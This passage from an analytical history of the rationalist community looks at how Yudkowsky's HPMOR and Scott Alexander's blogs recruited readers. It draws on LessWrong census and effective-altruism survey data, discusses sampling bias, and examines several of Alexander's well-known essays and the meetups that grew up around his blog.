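A later scene teaches the reader some genetics and shows why someone might prefer not to test a belief. Draco Malfoy's father has taught him that marriage with Muggles, people without magic, is making wizards weaker. Harry suggests that magic may depend on a single gene. A wizard would have two copies of the magical version, a Squib (a child of wizards who can't do magic) would have one, and a Muggle would have none. If so, about a quarter of the children of two Squibs should be wizards. Draco collects the family histories and finds roughly that proportion. He realises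 that he can no longer believe what his father taught him, and is so angry that he attacks Harry.

Yudkowsky openly used the novel to advertise the movement. He posted it on FanFiction.Net under the pen name "Less Wrong", so the forum's name appeared on every chapter. In his author's notes, he pointed readers who wanted to learn Harry's methods to LessWrong and announced CFAR's workshops.

Serial publication also helped bring readers to LessWrong. The story took five years to finish, and readers sometimes waited months for the next chapter. They spent the time arguing about clues, often on LessWrong, where a discussion of the novel could exceed 500 comments. Someone who came to guess the villain's plan was using the forum before reading any of the essays. Near the end, Yudkowsky left Harry surrounded by enemies and gave readers 60 hours to find him a way out. They would get a shorter and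 sadder ending if they failed, but they succeeded.

Members also used the book to recruit. After the 2013 census, one LessWrong user called it a good tool for encouraging others to join, and told people who finished it and wanted more to try LessWrong. Someone who arrived this way could truthfully answer either "HPMOR" or "a friend", but the census allowed only one answer. Some of the credit Yudkowsky gets in the surveys therefore belongs to readers who recommended his novel to friends.

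### The LessWrong census

The main source of evidence is the LessWrong census. According to *The LessWrong Community Census*, Alexander started it and others later took it over. He published the results for 2009 and for each year from 2011 to 2014. A user called Screwtape, who also supports rationalist meetups, has organised the census since the 2022 edition.

The number of survey responses rose from 166 in 2009 to 1,090 in 2011, 1,636 in 2013 and 3,083 in 2016. It fell to about 300 in 2017 and 61 in 2020, recovered to 186 in 2022 and 558 in 2023, then dropped to 279 in 2024. These totals are a poor guide to the movement's size. The peak came in 2016, when LessWrong itself was close to its lowest point. The organisers called that year's edition a "Diaspora Survey" and asked where readers had gone and about a successor to the site.

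Publicity probably explains much of the variation. In 2023 Screwtape got people to advertise the census in one place after another, and responses came in bursts in the day or two after each advertisement. The next year Screwtape had a busy December, publicized the census less, and received half as many responses. The percentages in each census are more useful than the totals, though they have problems too.

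In the 2013 survey, 400 respondents, or 24.4%, had come to LessWrong through HPMOR, and 55.7% had read all the chapters published by then. Some regular users had not realised how popular it was, and one called the referral figure "pretty shocking". The most recent censuses with published results had similar findings. The 2022 column comes from *2022 Survey Results*.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
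| Responses | 186 | 558 | 279 |
| Found LessWrong through HPMOR | 28.8% | 28.5% | 21.9% |
| Through a link on SSC or ACX | 9.0% | 16.3% | 17.3% |
| Through a friend | 13.6% | 11.1% | 12.7% |
| Through a link on another blog | 9.0% | 9.6% | 10.4% |
| Through a search engine | 16.4% | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| Had read all or nearly all of the Sequences | 39.7% | 38.2% | 41.1% |
| Had read at least half of the Sequences | 69.0% | 59.4% | 64.4% |

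Another census ran from December 2025 to January 2026. As of June 2026, LessWrong's *Surveys* index listed the census but no results.

HPMOR and Alexander's blogs together accounted for 45% of arrivals in 2023 and 39% in 2024. This strongly supports calling both men recruiters, especially as no other blogger comes close. Among 2024 respondents who named another blog or website that had led them to the site, none was mentioned more than twice. But more than half of respondents in both years arrived without either the novel or Alexander's blogs.

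HPMOR continued to bring people into the community years after Yudkowsky finished it. One LessWrong commenter had the impression that people joined when he wrote the Sequences and HPMOR, and stopped joining when he stopped. Screwtape checked this in 2023 by excluding survey respondents who had been in the community for more than five years. The remaining respondents had arrived at least three years after the last chapter, and HPMOR was still their most common route, at 21.5%, compared with 18.5% for SSC and ACX.

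SSC and ACX may since have caught up. Among the 42 people in the 2024 census who had joined within the past year, nine had come through Alexander's blogs and eight through HPMOR, a difference too small to be meaningful. The fall in HPMOR's overall share between 2023 and 2024 is also barely larger than chance could produce in random samples of that size, and these were not random samples.

An eighteen-year-old user who replied to the commenter had reached LessWrong through Alexander. The user came across an SSC post at about sixteen, liked it, read the blog's entire archive and then noticed LessWrong in its list of links. On LessWrong, the user read whatever looked interesting on the front page and never worked through the Sequences. Another user found a LessWrong article while searching for something else and read HPMOR only much later. Both became members without following the path that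 Yudkowsky's admirers tend to describe.

### What respondents had read

The claim that the Sequences are a shared canon depends more on how much of them people have read than on how people arrived. In all three recent censuses, a majority of respondents had read at least half of the Sequences, and about two-fifths had read all or nearly all, which is high for a work of this length. In 2023, 9% had never looked at them or had not heard of them, and another 17% had read some but less than a quarter.

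The essays also seem to have stayed with people. In 2022 Screwtape asked respondents to write in the most important lesson they had learned. The most frequent answers were conservation of expected evidence and making beliefs pay rent, both from Yudkowsky's essays. Each was named by eight people, only about 9% of those who answered. Asked for a favourite book, 15 of 113 people named HPMOR. The runner-up, Dan Simmons's science-fiction novel *Hyperion*, got five.

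Alexander's figures are lower. In 2023 a quarter of respondents had read all or nearly all of the Codex, a selection of his essays on LessWrong, and 49% had read at least half, while 12% had never heard of it. These answers don't show that Yudkowsky had more readers, because someone could have read hundreds of posts on SSC without knowing that the Codex existed.

Alexander's own surveys suggest the opposite. His blog's survey had 649 responses in 2014 and more than 8,000 in each year from 2018 to 2020. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2024* (2024) reports 5,981 responses, and its *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) reports 5,975. The 2024 survey had 21 times as many responses as that year's LessWrong census. This is partly because every ACX subscriber gets the survey by email, while LessWrong users have to notice a post.

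The readerships partly overlap. Nearly half of the respondents to the 2022 LessWrong census (88 people) had also taken that year's ACX survey, but they made up only about 1% of ACX respondents. In 2023, 34% of census respondents considered themselves members of the SSC and ACX community, another 34% answered "sorta" and 32% said no. According to Screwtape, ACX readers answered the equivalent question about LessWrong in roughly the same way. If a third of the 2024 ACX respondents considered themselves LessWrong members, that would be about 2,000 people, seven times as many as took the census, so the census evidently misses most of the people who feel they belong.

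This raises the question of whom a survey of rationalists should include. In *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments* (2025), Screwtape wanted to cover the wider diaspora as well as LessWrong's users, and invited questions from groups that had grown out of the site. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, also by Screwtape, compares ACX readers with the American public and treats either ACX's or LessWrong's readership as a reasonable approximation of the rationalist community. This is convenient for comparing rationalists with everyone else, but it doesn't help compare Yudkowsky's influence with Alexander's, because the result would depend largely on which readership was surveyed.

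### Recruits to effective altruism

The surveys of effective altruists are useful because people outside LessWrong run them and they cover a movement that neither writer founded. Anyone who first heard of effective altruism on LessWrong or SSC was at least reading the site, which introduced them to another movement.

LessWrong was a major route into effective altruism at first, but its role then shrank. The Longterm Wiki, citing Wikipedia, reports that 31% of survey respondents in 2014 had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong. That figure is second-hand, but it fits Mulcahy, Barnett and Hurford's more detailed analysis of the 2017 survey, which sorted respondents by the year they became involved. LessWrong was among the top three sources for every year from 2009 to 2015 and dropped out of the top five for 2016. Across the whole sample, personal contact came first, LessWrong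 second and SSC fourth. LessWrong's share was 12% in the 2018 survey and 9.6% in 2019.

SSC rose from 5% to 6.8% over the same two surveys. By *EA Survey 2022*, both LessWrong and Alexander's blogs had become less common first sources. ACX then recovered from 4.4% in 2022 to 8.4% in the next survey. Revisions to the list of answers make small changes hard to interpret, but it seems safe to say that LessWrong introduced a much smaller proportion of newcomers after about 2015. By then other organisations were recruiting effective altruists directly. The careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours accounted for 17% of those who joined in 2018 and 2019.

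Of the 58 respondents in 2019 who commented on having come through LessWrong, about a quarter mentioned HPMOR. They had found the forum through a Harry Potter story, and then a movement concerned with charity through the forum. Among the 35 who commented on SSC, six named the same essay, "Nobody Is Perfect, Everything Is Commensurable", in which Alexander recommends giving away a tenth of one's income. It was the only post that more than one of them mentioned, and it evidently helped recruit people to the movement.

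Among respondents who favoured work on AI and the long-term future, 26% had first heard of effective altruism on LessWrong, compared with 12% of the whole sample. Those who favoured work on global poverty were less likely to have first heard of it there. LessWrong may have persuaded its readers to care about AI or attracted people who already did, and knowing where they first heard of effective altruism isn't enough to tell which.

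### Who answers

None of these surveys uses a random sample. The standard approach in survey research, according to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, is probability sampling, in which researchers pick people at random from a list meant to cover the whole population. No such list exists for rationalists, so the organisers post a link, and people who see it choose whether to answer.

Enthusiasts are more likely to take the survey. In the 2024 census, 27% of respondents had written a post that reached LessWrong's front page. Screwtape did not believe this was true of LessWrong's users as a whole and attributed it to the kind of person who takes the survey. About half of respondents had also taken an earlier census, so the censuses partly survey the same people. Someone who writes for the front page has probably read more of the Sequences than someone who visits twice a year. The proportion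 of LessWrong users who have read them all is therefore likely to be well below 40%, though no one can say how far below.

Where the organisers advertise a survey matters as much. Alexander helped to distribute the 2017 survey of effective altruists through SSC, and Mulcahy and colleagues warned that the sample might therefore include too many SSC readers.

Suppose a movement has 10,000 members, of whom 1,000, or 10%, first heard of it through SSC. Of those 1,000 people, 600 still read the blog, as do 900 of the other 9,000 members. The organisers first advertise their survey only through channels that reach everyone equally, and a tenth of each group responds. They get 100 answers from people who came through SSC and 900 from everyone else, so they find the correct share of 10%.

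If Alexander also links to the survey and 40% of his readers respond instead of 10%, the number of responses changes as follows.

| | Still read SSC | Don't read SSC | Total responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came through SSC | 40% of 600 = 240 | 10% of 400 = 40 | 280 |
| Came another way | 40% of 900 = 360 | 10% of 8,100 = 810 | 1,170 |

Slate Star Codex's share is now 280 out of 1,450, or 19%. It has almost doubled, although the blog has recruited no additional people. The survey also has 45% more respondents, so it may look more reliable than before.

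The general rule has the same form as the odds calculation in Yudkowsky's mammography problem. If p is the true share, and r₁ and r₂ are the response rates of people who came through SSC and of everyone else, then:

observed odds = p / (1 − p) × r₁ / r₂

In the example, the response rates are 28% and 13%, so the link multiplies the odds by about 2.15, from 1:9 to roughly 2.15:9.

By the same rule, if only 10% of LessWrong's users in 2013 had come through HPMOR, they would have had to be about 2.9 times as likely to respond as everyone else to produce the census's 24.4%. That is possible, because people in the middle of a serial they love may visit a forum more often. But the figure was still 28.5% in 2023, eight years after the story ended, when that explanation was weaker. HPMOR's share is probably inflated, but a bias large enough to make the novel unimportant would be surprising.

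The effective altruism Facebook group provides a partial check on whether the survey had too many SSC readers. Its moderators required everyone who joined to say how they had heard of the movement, so the answers did not come only from volunteers. Mulcahy and colleagues compared 100 of these answers, from late 2017, with those of 406 survey respondents who belonged to the group and had joined the movement in 2016 or 2017. The results were close. Among the 406, the leading answers were personal contact, "other", 80,000 Hours, the book *Doing Good Better* and a TED talk. SSC was not among them, though it was in the top five for the whole survey. The survey may have had too many SSC readers, or SSC readers may avoid Facebook.

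A commenter on the 2017 results suggested a better remedy: analysing respondents separately by where they had found the survey. That would show how much each channel affects the answers, but not how many people each channel should represent. The way a survey is distributed can also understate the two writers' influence. In a later round with about 3,570 respondents, only 27 reached the survey through LessWrong, while 1,033 came from the EA Forum and 743 from 80,000 Hours. Some of LessWrong's apparent decline as a recruiter could be due to changes in how the survey was distributed.

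Respondents also misremember, which adds smaller errors. In one survey of effective altruists, six people said they had discovered the movement through 80,000 Hours in 2009 or 2010, before the organisation existed. In the 2023 LessWrong census, four people gave contradictory answers, saying that they had been in the community for five years or less and that they had been there since the days of Overcoming Bias. Someone who came across HPMOR, a LessWrong post and a rationalist friend in the same month may sincerely name the wrong one as their introduction ten years later, and a famous novel is easier to remember than a search result.

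The surveys also miss everyone who left. Suppose that HPMOR and a search engine each brought 1,000 people to LessWrong, and that after ten years 200 of the novel's readers remained but only 50 of the others. A survey taken then would suggest that HPMOR had recruited four times as many people, when in fact its readers were more likely to stay. The surveys also exclude people who read a few chapters, found Harry insufferable and never visited the forum. Without knowing how many such people there were, nobody can calculate what proportion of the novel's readers it recruited, or how many potential members it put off.

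## Scott Alexander's essays and the readership around them

Among the newest members in the 2024 LessWrong census, about as many had arrived through Alexander's blogs as through HPMOR. Yudkowsky used his novel to send readers to a forum and a body of lessons, while Alexander had neither to promote. But Alexander was a practiced writer who had been writing in public for about seven years before he opened SSC.

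### From a diary to a blog

From 2006 to 2013 Alexander kept a public diary on LiveJournal, an early blogging site. In *Small posts*, DirectedEvolution (2026) describes reading an archived copy. Alexander posted three to five times a week for years, so he must have written several hundred entries before he had anything to do with LessWrong. Most were short personal pieces about family events, travel and his frustrations, but a few were logic puzzles, and one was a sarcastic tribute to Turkmenbashi, the dictator of Turkmenistan. His friends left a few dozen goofy comments at most. He already wrote absurd humour, but the jokes rarely led to a larger point, and he hardly ever linked to other sites.

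DirectedEvolution found two changes in Alexander's writing. Around 2009 he began posting on LessWrong as Yvain, and his topics and format became more like the forum's. He published his challenge to "extreme rationality" in April 2009. In 2012 he started posting daily, and his posts began to show the structure of his later essays. Yudkowsky's forum therefore probably helped to make Alexander an essayist, though he had already found his voice on smaller subjects before he joined.

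Alexander started Slate Star Codex in February 2013. Three of its best-known essays, "Meditations on Moloch", "I Can Tolerate Anything Except The Outgroup" and "The Toxoplasma Of Rage", came out within five months of each other in 2014.

### How he writes

Many of Alexander's posts review a book or a body of research at length. In March 2020, for example, he went through the medical literature on face masks and concluded that they probably protected the public under some conditions, contrary to what American health officials were then advising.

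Other posts start from something trivial. Slate Star Codex's *Weak Men Are Superweapons* (2014) opens with a quarrel on Tumblr. "Alice" says she hates people who frivolously diagnose themselves with autism. "Beth", who diagnosed herself after careful research, takes this as an attack on her. Alexander uses the quarrel to explain how criticism of a group's worst members can hurt the rest, even if it is accurate.

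He is also funny, which is unusual among writers who review medical evidence. *Book Review* (2024), his Astral Codex Ten post on a book about a fashionable psychotherapy, is subtitled "Welp, the demons are back" and begins by explaining that there always has to be a hot new therapy. He writes fiction too. Early chapters of his serial novel *Unsong*, about people who speak the secret names of God, drew up to 321 comments each.

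Alexander often writes an objection in the reader's voice and then answers it. He follows up essays with selections of readers' comments, including ones that correct him. In one open thread on Slate Star Codex, he asked two commenters who had been arguing to write a joint account of what experts in the field agreed on and what they still disputed. Many of his posts also carry an "epistemic status" note on how confident he is. A reader who sees him concede points in public has some reason to trust him the next time, though this means trusting Alexander himself as well as his arguments.

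### "Meditations on Moloch"

In "Meditations on Moloch", Alexander asks why people keep up arrangements that nobody likes. The title refers to a demon in Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl" who stands for everything monstrous in modern civilisation. Alexander interprets Moloch as a pattern of incentives that no one designed, and he gives fourteen examples, including arms races, cancer and the US Congress.

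His third example comes from *The Non-Libertarian FAQ*, which he wrote about five years before reposting it on Slate Star Codex in 2017. A thousand companies each own a fish farm on the same lake. In clean water each would earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1. If all of them pollute, nobody earns anything. Someone then invents a filter that costs $300 a month, all the companies install it, and each earns $700.

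One farmer, Steve, gets tired of paying and disconnects his filter. He now earns $999, while the others earn $699. They see that Steve is doing better and disconnect theirs too. If k farms have no filter, each of them earns 1,000 − k dollars and each of the others earns 700 − k.

| Farms without a filter | Profit without a filter | Profit with a filter | Total profit on the lake |
|---|---|---|---|
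| 0 | – | $700 | $700,000 |
| 1 | $999 | $699 | $699,300 |
| 300 | $700 | $400 | $490,000 |
| 400 | $600 | $300 | $420,000 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – | $0 |

A farmer who disconnects his filter saves $300 and loses $1 to dirtier water. He gains $299 no matter how many others have disconnected, while the other 999 farmers lose $999 between them. Once more than 300 have disconnected, even the polluters earn less than they did when everyone used a filter. But any polluter who reconnects loses another $299, so none does. The farmers can all end up earning nothing even if they understand what is happening.

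Alexander draws a general rule from such cases. If people are competing for one thing and can get more of it by giving up something else they value, those who give it up win, and the rest must do the same or drop out. Everyone ends up in about the same relative position as before, but without the thing they valued. Another of his examples is an island of rats who make art until food runs short. Rats who forage instead of making art leave more descendants, and after some generations no artists remain.

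"Meditations on Moloch" tends to blur the difference between how its rats and its fish farmers reach a bad result. The artistic rats die out whatever they want. A farmer who keeps his filter still makes a profit until 700 of his neighbours have disconnected theirs, so he can afford to keep it until then, and whether the lake is ruined depends on what the farmers care about.

The main objection comes from Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, which argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are 100% selfish, and that a small change, to 95%, would give niceness a chance. Real people do often cooperate, but the arithmetic of the lake example is less encouraging. Suppose that 95% selfish means a farmer gives his neighbours' losses a twentieth of the weight he gives his own. Disconnecting his filter gains him $299 and costs his neighbours $999, which he counts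 as about $50, so by his own weighing he is still $249 better off and disconnects. He would have to give their losses about 30% of the weight of his own before he kept the filter.

A little goodwill achieves more if the farmers can punish one another. If each of the other 999 were willing to make life worse for Steve by 30 cents a month, they would wipe out his gain. Alexander accepts this, and lists coordination as one of four things that hold such traps in check. He counts friendships and social codes as coordination, as well as governments. The other three are spare resources, physical limits, and the need to satisfy customers or voters. He expects technology to weaken those three, which leads the essay to artificial intelligence.

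Libertarians had a separate complaint about the fish farms. Nintil's *The Non-Non-Libertarian FAQ* recommends combining free markets with non-market institutions and properly defined property rights, so that people pay for the harm they do others. If someone owned the lake and charged $300 a month for polluting it, Steve would keep his filter. But somebody has to enforce the owner's rights, so the disagreement is partly about which kind of enforcement is better.

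Another weak point is Alexander's suggestion that a monarch stands outside all competition and so escapes the trap. He does not recommend monarchy, since the monarch might be another Stalin, but readers also disputed the premise. A king has to keep the support of his generals and officials, and rivals compete to replace him.

The essay was influential all the same. Some admirers have called it life-changing, according to Insurrealist's *Rat King 1518*, and "Moloch" became a standard term. A researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute began a LessWrong post, *Moloch*, by telling readers to read Alexander first, and added that the institute might try to research the idea. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz opened a series of his own with *Moloch Hasn’t Won*, which summarises the fourteen examples. Economists had studied problems of this kind for decades, but Alexander set an agenda for other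 rationalists by getting them to write about these problems under the name he had chosen.

### "I Can Tolerate Anything Except The Outgroup"

*I Can Tolerate Anything Except The Outgroup*, which LessWrong reposted in 2017, begins with a detective story by G. K. Chesterton. Townspeople readily forgive a nobleman for killing his brother in a duel, then want to lynch him when they learn what really happened. The priest, Father Brown, forgives more grudgingly, but he does so in both cases. He tells the townspeople that they pardon only the sins they don't think sinful.

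Alexander defines tolerance as respect and kindness towards an outgroup. He imagines an emperor who boasts to a Buddhist master about all the minorities he has tolerated. The master asks what he thinks of gay people, and the emperor says he has nothing against them. The master replies that the emperor therefore earns no merit by tolerating them.

Alexander argues that people seldom dislike those who differ from them most. The Nazis got on well with the Japanese, who were very different from them, but murdered German Jews, who spoke their language and lived on the same streets. He defines an outgroup as "proximity plus small differences".

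He then divides Americans into tribes defined more by culture than by votes. The Red Tribe is typically conservative, evangelical and fond of guns, football and country music. The Blue Tribe is liberal, vaguely agnostic and highly educated. The two live side by side but barely meet. Polls suggested that 46% of Americans were creationists, yet Alexander could not think of one among the roughly 150 people he knew. If his acquaintances were a random sample of a country split roughly in half, the odds against this would be about 10^45 to 1. His point is that they are not a random sample. Nobody he knew had set out to avoid creationists, but they had sorted themselves by schools, jobs and restaurants.

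It is easy to tolerate people who are remote from one's own life. Many of Alexander's liberal friends were disgusted when other people celebrated Osama bin Laden's death. When Margaret Thatcher died some years later, the most common response on his Facebook page was to quote "Ding Dong, The Witch Is Dead". He believed that most of these friends would have agreed, if asked, that bin Laden was the worse person. But bin Laden was remote from their lives, while Thatcher stood for people they had argued with.

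Alexander also cited stronger evidence than his Facebook page, a study in which the political scientists Iyengar and Westwood asked people to choose between scholarship candidates whose CVs hinted at their race or their party. Democrats favoured their own side by about 80 to 20 and Republicans by 69 to 31. Race had a much smaller effect, with white participants favouring black candidates by 56 to 44.

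Partisan and racial bias are less comparable than they look. People choose a party, and the choice reveals some of their opinions, so someone who marks down a Young Republican may be judging what that student believes. Partisan dislike is also more socially acceptable than racial prejudice, so people in an experiment have less reason to hide it. Alexander insists that racism does more harm, because it falls on a few people with little power, whereas the parties are roughly balanced. The comparison still supports the narrower claim that people who are proud of their tolerance can be very intolerant of neighbours whose politics differ from theirs.

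Alexander raises the most awkward objection himself, in a final part that begins "This essay is bad and I should feel bad". He had enjoyed writing thousands of words against the Blue Tribe. He reasons that people don't enjoy criticising their own side, and concludes that the Blue Tribe was his outgroup and that he had done what he was warning against. He also predicts that others will use the post as a weapon, and *Alvy Singer Liberals*, a column in The American Conservative, did quote it at length against liberals.

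Alexander thought his own side was a half-formed "Grey Tribe". Earlier in the essay, he had described it in a parenthesis as libertarian and atheist, fond of blogs and Uber, and inclined to call football "sportsball". He told readers to ignore it there, but the phrase caught on in Silicon Valley, and many people use it to mean the rationalists. The libertarian label fits them rather badly. In the 2024 ACX survey, about 20% of respondents called themselves libertarian, 35% liberal and 30% social democratic.

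### "The Toxoplasma Of Rage"

Alexander published *The Toxoplasma Of Rage* in December 2014, and three weeks later the New Statesman, a British political magazine, reprinted it as *PETA, Ferguson, jihad, Doctor Who, rape, and kitten pics*. He begins with PETA, an animal rights group that had offered to pay the water bills of poor families in Detroit if they stopped eating meat. Many people responded with abuse. Hardly anyone has heard of Vegan Outreach, a charity that does responsible work for the same cause. Most people who learn about factory farming already dislike it, so activists lack attention rather than agreement. PETA gets attention by making people angry, including people who might otherwise have sided with it.

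Alexander proposes two reasons why disputed cases spread, the first of which is signalling. A large diamond shows that its owner is rich because it is useless, whereas glasses show only that someone has bad eyesight. Similarly, believing an accusation backed by video shows no special loyalty to victims, because everybody believes it. Someone who wants to show loyalty does better with a doubtful case. The second reason is that opponents help spread whatever enrages them. They link to it to attack it, their attacks anger the original side, and each round reaches more people.

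Alexander's main example is the deaths of two black men in the summer of 2014. A video showed a New York police officer putting Eric Garner in a chokehold. In Ferguson, Missouri, an officer shot Michael Brown, and witnesses disagreed about what had happened. Among white people with an opinion, 63% sided with Garner and 73% sided with the officer who shot Brown. Garner died first, but Brown's death dominated the news for months, and Alexander thinks this was because Americans could fight over it. He suspects that the focus on Brown harmed the protesters' cause. Support for police body cameras, which the protesters wanted, rose from about 80% in rough polls beforehand to about 90% afterwards, while white people's confidence that the police treated races equally rose from 35% to 52%.

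The title of "The Toxoplasma of Rage" refers to a parasite that infects rats, changes their behaviour so that cats eat them, breeds in the cats and passes back to rats. Alexander thinks some ideas also spread between two hosts. In his example, terrorist attacks make Americans demand bombing, and bombing recruits terrorists, so the two sides sustain each other even though they are enemies.

Alexander included himself among the beneficiaries. His posts about charity, which he considered the most useful things he wrote, drew around 2,000 views each, while those he tagged "things i will regret writing" drew around 16,000.

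These figures fit the theory but don't prove it, because a writer may also put more work and feeling into the posts he expects to regret. The choice of Brown and Garner is a bigger problem, because Ferguson also had riots and a heavily armed police response, which would have made news however people judged the shooting. Indisputable cases also sometimes spread. In May 2020 a bystander filmed a Minneapolis police officer killing George Floyd. Politicians of both parties condemned the killing, and it set off some of the largest protests in American history.

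Alexander accounted for such cases by allowing that an obvious outrage can spread if people fight over the response to it, as they did over the protests of 2020. But people disagree about how to respond to almost every big story, so with this addition the theory rules out very little. That is a serious fault by the standard of Yudkowsky's essay "Making Beliefs Pay Rent," which argues that beliefs should limit what we expect to observe. The weaker claim that dispute helps a story spread is easier to defend.

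Near the end, Alexander writes that activists dig their own graves "under Moloch", and expects readers to know the essay on Moloch he had published that summer. Like Yudkowsky, he was building a canon by linking new posts to old ones.

### What grew around the blog

ACX had about 125,000 Substack subscribers by August 2026, according to Slime Mold Time Mold's *Meet the Meetups Czar*. The figure includes people who don't pay, since Alexander makes about 95% of his posts free. Slime Mold Time Mold, a blog that Alexander's example helped inspire, singles out ACX for the strength of its community.

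Much of that community began in the open threads, regular posts under which readers can discuss anything. Slate Star Codex's *Open Thread 53.75* (2016) drew 946 responses. Alexander still posts them, and Astral Codex Ten's *Sitemap* (2026) lists number 429 among that spring's posts. He also uses them for announcements and requests. In one on Slate Star Codex, he thanked people for coming to a meetup in California, collected the names of good psychiatrists and reported a poll on how to sort the comments. A reader had already sent code for the new sorting.

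Readers also set up their own places to talk. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 238* describes the blog's subreddit, bulletin board and Discord chat server as unofficial. Jacob (2018), in *deluks917 on online communities*, interviewed the reader who created the Discord server. This reader had commented on Slate Star Codex under several names and attended a few meetups in New York, and later moved into a rationalist house there that often hosted the meetup. Another reader, who recorded the posts as a podcast, recalled on Astral Codex Ten handing it over to someone else.

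The meetups are the most visible result. Sam Kriss wrote in Harper's Magazine in 2026 that they took place in about two hundred cities, which is close to the blog's own count. *Meetups Everywhere 2021* (Astral Codex Ten, 2021) listed 170 cities, one of them a town of 1,526 people in Wyoming, and Alexander hoped to attend about 15 of the meetups. *Meetups Everywhere 2025* (Screwtape and Alexander, 2025) and *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) each listed more than 180. The network has lasted, but it has grown only slightly in five years. The number of cities is also a poor guide to the number of people who attend. A group in Northampton, Massachusetts, usually gets four to six.

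Alexander's part in this is small but hard to replace. Twice a year he asks for volunteers and publishes the list. Skyler, who posts on LessWrong as Screwtape, compiles it with help from the LessWrong team. Skyler also runs the census and holds the title of Meetups Czar, a post that Skyler has joked on Astral Codex Ten is elective only in the sense that Alexander has the one vote. Local volunteers choose the place and host the evening. The organisers' guide explains why an announcement is needed by describing a coordination problem like those in "Meditations on Moloch". A dozen people in one city would each go to a meetup if somebody held one, but each assumes that nobody would come to theirs. A post that all of them read solves the problem.

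| Activity | What Alexander does | What readers do |
|---|---|---|
| Open threads | Posts them and picks out good comments | Supply the discussion |
| Meetups | Calls for hosts and publishes the list twice a year | Compile the list, host and attend |
| Discord, subreddit, podcast | Links to them | Run them |
| Book review contest | Announces it and publishes the finalists | Write the reviews and vote for the winner |
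| Forecasting contest | Announces it and reports the results | Put probabilities on future events and help to run it |
| ACX Grants | Chooses which projects get money, with advice | Apply, advise and contribute funds |

Alexander decides who gets the grants, but in most of the other activities he provides an audience and readers do the rest. Frickel and Gross thought a movement needs places where members can meet potential recruits repeatedly, and the meetups provide them.

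The format also works without Alexander. Karlsson (2026), in *Escaping Flatland meetups summer*, listed gatherings for readers of another blog in 47 cities and 22 countries. In *Meetups in July and August 2026*, Karlsson passed on Alexander's advice to hosts, such as having people write topics on their name tags. Popular writers can evidently get volunteers by asking, so the ACX meetups alone are weak evidence that Alexander's readers are unusually devoted to him.

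### Two prose styles and their imitators

Yudkowsky usually writes as a teacher with a conclusion in mind. He sets a puzzle, such as whether a falling tree makes a sound if no one hears it, and takes the reader through it one step at a time. Alexander more often presents case after case until a pattern appears, then worries openly about whether he has been fair. Most of his essays make sense alone, so readers can share them individually, whereas Yudkowsky's depend on one another. *Cultivating Gardens*, a history of the community, recounts that its writer discovered the community in 2016 when a friend sent a link to a single Slate Star Codex post.

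One commenter on Slate Star Codex recalled at first thinking Alexander a genius and rating him above Yudkowsky. The philosopher Kenneth Pike argued in Quillette's *Scott Alexander, Philosopher King of the Weird People* that Alexander's approach to writing matters more than what he writes. Pike admired his humility and his habit of explaining some beliefs more persuasively than the people who hold them.

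The critic Sheon Han thinks other writers have copied Alexander's approach badly. *Rat Traps*, Han's 2024 essay for the magazine Asterisk, treats rationalist blogging as a literary genre that has gone through birth, promise, imitation and decline. Han had enjoyed these blogs since 2015 without joining the community, and found them "frequently insightful" as well as pompous. Over time, Han argues, they filled up with clichés. Bloggers repeated "updating", "legibility" and "Bayesian" until the words meant little, and put an epistemic status on everything because Alexander had. They read the same few books and cited one another. Han thought the community was turning into a fandom rather than a cult, with Alexander as "a father figure whose approval everyone craves".

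Han is harder on Yudkowsky's prose than on Alexander's. One recent post Han examined, on universal basic income, has imaginary friends asking convenient questions in an unbroken 181-word paragraph, followed by a lecture about an invented country. Han could forgive this in the Sequences, which Yudkowsky wrote in his twenties, but was disappointed that Yudkowsky had never grown out of it. SSC, by contrast, owed part of its early success to its style. Han describes the outgroup essay as a fresh statement of things people already knew and had stopped noticing. Alexander would probably accept that description, since he introduced the essay with a note that it wasn't especially original. Han considers such restatement valuable because people rarely take in a truth they have heard many times in the same words.

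Han's case relies on a critic's impressions and a handful of posts. Nobody has counted how often the clichés appear, or checked whether rationalist blogs share more of them than, say, economics blogs do. The complaint is still plausible, because people can easily use the vocabulary of the Sequences in place of an argument. Pike's essay contains a partial answer, which is that writers should copy the fairness to opponents rather than the mannerisms. But the mannerisms are much easier to copy. Alexander himself has kept changing the form of his posts, which in 2026 include a photo-essay about a protest.

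From reading Alexander's LiveJournal, DirectedEvolution concluded that he developed his voice by spending years amusing himself and a few friends. DirectedEvolution advises new writers to do the same before they try to become a leading figure in any movement. A commenter, Bendini, replied that the advice was good but hollow, because LiveJournal still exists but the conditions that made it a good place to learn in 2009 disappeared long ago.

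## What happened when each writer fell silent or moved

If people gather around a writer, some of them should leave when the writing stops and reappear wherever it resumes. Yudkowsky and Alexander have each left a site where they had a large readership, so we can check whether this happened. A loss of readers is weak evidence by itself, because other contributors may leave at the same time, the software may decay, or the public may lose interest in forums. Readers who reappear at the writer's new site were probably following the writer, but if the old site revives without the writer, the venue mattered more.

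### LessWrong after the Sequences

Yudkowsky stopped posting daily in May 2009, about three months after LessWrong opened. Traffic then rose for almost three years, which suggests that readers had not come only for his essays. The averages below come from daily figures up to January 2017 that Rice published in *LessWrong analytics post*.

| Month | Visits a day | Page views a day | Pages per visit |
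|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 2,300 | 8,800 | 3.8 |
| April 2012 | 10,500 | 32,400 | 3.1 |
| April 2013 | 10,000 | 26,500 | 2.7 |
| April 2014 | 7,800 | 19,400 | 2.5 |
| April 2015 | 8,100 | 18,700 | 2.3 |
| April 2016 | 6,200 | 12,100 | 1.9 |
| October 2016 | 5,300 | 9,500 | 1.8 |

In those three years, Yudkowsky was writing HPMOR and sending its readers to the forum, but other people's writing had also begun to attract new readers. According to *LessWrong analytics (February 2009 to January 2017)*, the post with the most unique page views was Muehlhauser's "How to Be Happy", with about 482,000.

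LessWrong's decline began in early 2012, before either man had left, so their departures could not have started it, though they may have made it worse. Alexander opened SSC in February 2013, and the *Timeline of the rationality community* records that Yudkowsky advertised a medical start-up on LessWrong the following month.

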